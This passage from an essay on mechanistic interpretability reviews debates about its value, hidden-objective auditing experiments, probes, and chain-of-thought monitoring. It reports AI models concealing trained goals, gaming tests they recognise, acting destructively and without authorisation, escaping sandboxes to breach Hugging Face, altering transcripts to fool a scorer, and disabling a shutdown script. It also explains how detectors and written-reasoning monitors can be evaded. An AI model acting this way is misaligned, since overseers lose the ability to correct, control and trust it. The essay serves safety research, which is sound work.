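Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. He considered interpretability the clearest route to a principled understanding of deep learning and thought that was reason enough to do it, though he agreed that too many junior researchers had probably chosen it. Segerie wanted AI that is safe by design, and Ngo answered that designing it would require knowing what happens inside the network.

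Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind saw interpretability work as a bet on giving alignment researchers new abilities. For example, if two AI systems debate a question in front of a judge, each might be able to criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. After an accident, researchers might be able to find out whether the model had been deceptive or had merely lacked a relevant fact. Shah also pointed out that some objections to interpretability apply much more widely. Any method of building aligned models might also help to build more capable ones, and a model might learn to trick any method used in training. Someone who accepts those objections should therefore oppose nearly all technical alignment work, not only interpretability.

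Ryan Greenblatt took a middle position. He thought piecing together a model from its smallest parts would be useful only if it succeeded on an enormous scale, and estimated that a good explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 200,000 pages. He was more hopeful about methods that look for high-level properties directly. Shah mostly agreed, and said he had been defending this wider category.

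Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. He still believed the main point of his list, that interpretability could help in many ways. He thought it was better to have several of those ways in mind than to plan backwards from one fragile argument.

In that reply, Ngo explains why a young science deserves support but gives no reason to expect results before the dangerous systems arrive. Segerie's own later review is more informative on that point. Segerie had become more optimistic about the field and thought it had been slightly too strong to call audits for deception "out of reach". Segerie also thought the warning that useful results would be too dangerous to publish had probably been wrong, because interpretability had not significantly improved capabilities. But Segerie still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic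 model.

The alternative, reading a model's written reasoning, has become harder since 2023, as OpenAI's difficulty in monitoring GPT-6 Astra illustrates. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes the evaluation company Apollo as warning that the model's low rate of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests was not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often noticed that it was being tested.

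### Audits in practice

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, an experiment on the auditing argument. They gave a model a secret goal and challenged four teams to find it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human. The Anthropic team wrote documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or needless decimal places, and trained the model on these documents. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of the flaws and trained it not to admit this. The model also exploited flaws they had not rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it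 had learned a general goal of getting high scores from the reward model and not just a list of habits.

Three of the four teams found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages, without access to its parameters or training data. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing the goal, so the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped.

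The replication used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Two conversational tricks that had sometimes worked on Anthropic's model almost never worked on this one. One of them had exposed the flaws in Anthropic's model in 11.4% of attempts. A sparse autoencoder contained a feature that became active whenever the Llama model exploited a flaw, whether it was recommending a film or quoting a country's population. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and Sheshadri and colleagues weren't sure that an auditor who found it would have guessed the goal.

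Ordinary conversation did better in a much larger test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and deny it. An AI agent investigated each model with various sets of tools and could make up to ten guesses. It succeeded about 37% of the time with chat alone, and more than half the time with the best tools, which used another model to produce many varied prompts. The results for five interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one fairly easy group, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations.

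Some large successes don't show up in the averages. One model quietly argued against regulating AI. In one version, the agent never discovered this by chatting with the model, but it succeeded 88% of the time when it could question a network trained to describe the model's internal activity. In other cases, a tool produced the right evidence, but the agent ignored it or followed a false lead.

These results support Segerie's view, but the comparison may be unfair to interpretability, because many of the models revealed their hidden behavior in conversation. *Pando* (2026) compares models that explain their decisions faithfully with models that give misleading explanations or none. Prompting did at least as well as every internal method on the faithful models. An auditor worried about deception cares most about the others. On those, most internal methods failed, but some helped, especially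 one that measures how sensitive a decision is to each part of the input.

Results also depend on which behaviour is planted. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which covers medical models with hidden biases, three internal methods all helped an agent discover a bias about race, but steering made the agent worse at discovering one about age. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers plant such behaviours with narrow extra training, so it is unclear whether a tool that finds them would find a fault that arose naturally.

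The best evidence on natural faults comes from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Using their text descriptions of the model's internals, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The behaviour was visible without interpretability, but interpretability helped the team trace its cause. This was the kind of debugging that Nanda had worried about.

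The audit also found cases in which Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without saying so, which makes good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. Nobody can directly check what a model believes, but the descriptions suggested that it believed it was being tested more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The descriptions contain some invented details. For a passage about a dynasty, one might name a king whom the passage never mentions, so the researchers looked for recurring themes and checked them with other methods.

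Later audits examined misconduct more closely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview took reckless and unauthorised actions, and that Anthropic found features related to concealment and manipulation. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes acted destructively to achieve a user's goal, and that evidence from the model's internals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

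Tests of behaviour could not easily have reached this conclusion, because an innocent mistake and a knowing violation can look identical from outside. Segerie's objection about guns still applies, since a model may represent wrongdoing without that representation affecting what it does. The finding also didn't prevent the model's release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the same assessment covers, to the public that month.

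## Whether it can catch a deceptive model, and in time

In most of these experiments, researchers had planted the models' hidden behaviours. A model that became deceptive by itself, and knew that people would examine it, might be harder to read. One chapter of the podcast episode is about whether AI models will resist interpretation. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda had already given a reason to think that resisting would be difficult for them.

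### Thoughts without feedback

Training scores a network only on its outputs, so it gives the model no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, including whether a researcher could read a plan to deceive in them. A model could therefore become extremely good at fooling people with its answers without becoming any harder to read inside. Nanda thought that if sophisticated aliens were reading his own mind, he would have no idea how to hide deceptive thoughts from their tools.

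Others in his discussion group had the opposite intuition, that a model expecting a scan might not find it so hard to keep its thoughts innocent. Nanda's argument also has a gap, because training that doesn't push a model to hide its thoughts doesn't push it to make them readable either, so researchers still need tools that can read them.

Some later evidence fits the argument. In an interview that 80,000 Hours released in September 2025, Nanda described his team's experiments with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model help with something it would normally refuse. The jailbroken models often helped, but they still represented the request as harmful, and a probe could detect this even for kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data. The host, Robert Wiblin, gave the success rate as 99.9%. Nanda said this was technically true but would impress people more than it should.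 The probe detected harmful requests from users rather than harmful intentions in the model, and people had had little opportunity to try to defeat it.

### Putting the tools into training

The argument about missing feedback stops working if developers use interpretability tools to train the model. Suppose they add a penalty, so that training minimises

L(*f*(*x*)) + λ*D*(**a**)

where **a** is the model's internal activity, *D* is a detector's score for deception and λ is the weight of the penalty. Training can now reduce the error by making the model less deceptive, or by changing its internal activity until the detector no longer notices the deception. The formula rewards both equally. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the second outcome to synaptic connections rearranging themselves, since the model doesn't have to want to evade the detector for this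 to happen.

Nanda therefore preferred to keep the tools for auditing finished models. The people in his group who disagreed argued that a sophisticated deceiver might fool the tools, but it would have to develop from an unsophisticated one that couldn't. If the tools were used to penalise the early version, training would move away from deception before the later version could appear. Nanda's list also includes a weaker hope, that fooling the tools would be possible but difficult, which would push training towards honest models.

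The argument about the route holds only if deception develops gradually and the tool can recognise its crude early forms. The modular addition network gives some support to the first assumption, because its general algorithm formed slowly, long before test results improved. But nobody had a detector that could recognise early forms of deception. Using the tool only for audits creates much less pressure to evade it. Even so, a developer who retrains every model that fails and releases the first one that passes is still selecting partly for deceptive models that the audit misses.

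### Two years, a day or all the time

The scale of success that Nanda gave on AXRP ran from two years of work on one system to a verdict in a day and automated checks. It also included measurements that developers could use in training, despite his doubts the year before. Two years now looks far too long. Claude Fable 5 reached version 5.2 within six months of its release, so a team that took two years would be reporting on a model its developer had replaced several times. Researchers also have more to explain, because the circuits they knew in 2023 mostly accounted for a model's choice of the next token. In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the behaviour that matters now is large models reasoning at length and acting in complicated environments, and that most existing techniques struggle with it.

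The field has grown too, from a handful of people around 2020 to a few hundred by 2025. It has made the most progress at the fast end of Nanda's scale. Probes are cheap enough to run every time someone uses a model. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that monitoring has to be cheap, because an expensive monitor could double what Google spends on running Gemini. He also cited work by Hoagy Cunningham at Anthropic finding that probes work on frontier models, including for requests about biological weapons and serious cybercrime.

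But a probe checks for one thing, while Nanda's scale was about judging whether the whole model is deceptive. No team has shown that it can do that reliably, whether in a day or in two years. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-deployment audits can catch a model that researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly. A deceptive model would be harder to catch because it would behave well during the audit.

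Interpretability may play little part in an urgent investigation, as an incident in July 2026 showed. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked into ways of altering these transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated.

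Henry says the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report. Better tools might not have helped METR, since it could not query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. So besides speed, investigators need someone to keep the model available and give them access to it.

### People and AI systems who could help

Listeners who wanted to help could turn to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts Nanda had recently published. It sorts research problems by difficulty so that newcomers can choose one. Many are about small models, which take little computing power to study.

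His advice has changed since then. By 2025 Nanda thought that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research, though it still needed people. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves toy models and GPT-2 Small off its list of good places to start, because a researcher can too easily spend months on quirks that don't occur in frontier models. It recommends a few days of trying prompts, steering and probes before anything more elaborate. It also recommends limiting open-ended exploration, ideally to about two weeks, and then looking for a way to test the findings. Someone outside the big companies can still do this with open models.

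Nanda's 2022 list also has a plan in case interpretability takes too much human labour. People would build an aligned, roughly human-level AI system, give it interpretability tools, and have it interpret more powerful systems. Parts of this now exist. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to help choose which neurons to examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents their text descriptions of a model's internal activity and asked them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

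Jacob Steinhardt, who worked with Nanda on the modular addition paper, proposes a more ambitious version in *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026). He would train an AI system on a large collection of experiments on another model, so that people could ask it, for example, whether that model has an objective it wouldn't disclose. This could solve the shortage of labour, but people would then have to decide whether to trust the interpreting system. Steinhardt therefore wants it to produce data that people can justifiably trust. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that if people get the early stages right, they can be pretty confident that a system isn't sabotaging them, and that this might make them more confident about the next generation, though he immediately added, "Or maybe not."

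### Giving up on guarantees

Nanda's May 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argues that interpreting a neural network isn't enough to be confident it isn't deceptive. He was answering people who believe that it is enough, and that nobody can trust a network without interpreting it. Ruling out deception would require understanding so much of the model that the remainder couldn't contain any. Current methods leave far too much unexplained and make errors in what they do explain. Tests of behaviour can't settle the question either, because a capable deceiver would pass them. He concluded that no existing line of research was on course to provide highly reliable checks on a superintelligent system, and that interpretability should be one of several layers of defence.

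The interview with Wiblin gives a good example of how a real finding can mislead. David Bau's group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. But later researchers found that if someone told the model they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it answered "Rome". The edit had apparently made the link to Rome strong enough to override the old fact without deleting it.

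That mistake would be dangerous if the fact were about weapons. Shone and Dunlap examined several "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most appear to hide it instead. Nanda pointed out that breaking the suppression is much easier than recreating the knowledge from nothing.

He still thought that finding deceptive models with medium reliability would be "incredibly helpful". As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 200 models are deceptive, and that an audit catches 90% of these and passes all the honest ones. Ten deceptive models and 100 honest ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 9% chance of being deceptive, down from 50% before the audit. If a second safeguard independently catches 90% of the remaining deceptive models, one is left among 101, which lowers the chance to about 1%. But if the second safeguard misses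 the same ten models as the first, the chance stays at about 9%.

Wiblin calls this the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several layers protect people as long as their holes don't line up. By the same reasoning, interpretability is worth adding even when it is no more accurate than ordinary testing, as in many of the auditing experiments, if it catches models that conversation misses. Nobody knows how independent the layers would be, and a model clever enough to fool one may well be better at fooling the others.

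Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his view had gone from a low chance that interpretability is "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it is "a medium big deal". He did not regret having tried for more.

### Pragmatic interpretability

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes pragmatic interpretability as choosing a concrete safety problem and using whatever method measurably helps. A team starts with a goal for future models, such as stopping them from acting differently when they know they are being tested. It then picks a "proxy task", a version of the problem it can attempt on a current model, and tries the simplest methods first.

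The team made the change partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 on. It thought it would have learned faster by testing whether they helped with real tasks instead of measuring how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity. The autoencoders' errors showed no sign of going away, and larger ones found new concepts in what smaller ones had failed to rebuild. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly valued work that would be useful in two to five, in case human-level AI came soon.

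The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In the company's usual alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activity on one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction representing "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

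The researchers only partly understood the model, but that was enough to show that the original result was unreliable. However, another possible explanation for the 8% is that the direction included something related to misalignment, and subtracting it caused the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues didn't think so, but they said it was important to check.

Their other main example needed no access to the model's internals. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Nanda suspected this might be real resistance. His colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the chain of thought and found that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the team told it that shutting down took priority over the problems, it always complied.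 Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

### Objections to the change

Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability against Segerie, was sceptical of the new approach. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he repeated that nobody can foresee the uses of new science, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. He thought that much of AI safety had stopped even trying to solve misalignment, and that "everyone sure seems to have given up". One commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people do expect such improvements to reduce the risk substantially.

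Nanda and colleagues conceded that undirected science might well produce the most important insights. They disagreed among themselves about how much of it to do and wanted some of the field to continue it, but they believed researchers already did too much of it because they enjoy it. Ngo's examples don't settle this, because Newton and Darwin weren't working to a deadline, and a list of great discoveries leaves out all the curious people who found nothing. The case for the pragmatic approach is stronger the sooner dangerous systems will arrive.

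*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay from 2026, argues more specifically that interpretability takes substantial resources and, under the new approach, has to compete with simple methods that don't. According to the essay, the work that survives will be whatever wins that competition, even if it explains nothing. Its example is the text descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, because nobody can trace which part of a model's activity led to a given statement, and some statements are invented. That is a serious problem for a monitor, but it matters less in an investigation, where researchers can check a suggestion by other means.

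Other people still argue for the original goal. Leo Gao's *Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends trying to fully understand networks from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* contrasts his position with Nanda's and looks for an approach that keeps what is right in both. Cammarata's later claim that most neurons are readable is also partly an argument that Nanda's team gave up too soon. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, by contrast, thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and that the field had deferred too much to Chris Olah. He did thank Nanda for changing course openly, when most people do so quietly.

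### When models stop writing it down

Anthropic's interpretability team, arguably the home of the ambitious approach, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It will also continue basic research on how models think and generalise.

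One reason for the change is that chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, may be getting weaker. Nanda told Wiblin in 2025 that it was "so convenient", yet "also very fragile". Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. In a study he worked on, some models said yes when asked whether magnesium has a larger atomic number than aluminium. The same models also said yes when asked the reverse, and gave plausible reasons each time. Nanda thought expecting written reasoning to be accurate every time set too high a standard. A monitor doesn't need a perfect account of every answer, as long as a model can't carry out something as difficult as an escape or sabotage without writing down part of the plan.

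The break-in at Hugging Face suggests how useful this can be. In a report that Henry quotes, OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

But the protection only covers tasks that are too hard for a model to do without writing. As models do more of their reasoning internally, as Claude Mythos 5.2 can, they could complete more such plans without leaving evidence in the text. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The two teams made much the same change for partly opposite reasons. Nanda's team had been impressed by how much it could learn from simple methods such as reading the chain of thought, while Anthropic's is preparing for that method to become less reliable.

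Internal monitors revive the 2022 dispute. When a monitor detects something bad during training, the obvious response is to train the model until the warnings stop. But Nanda expected the model's thoughts to remain readable because it received no feedback on them, and this training would provide that feedback.
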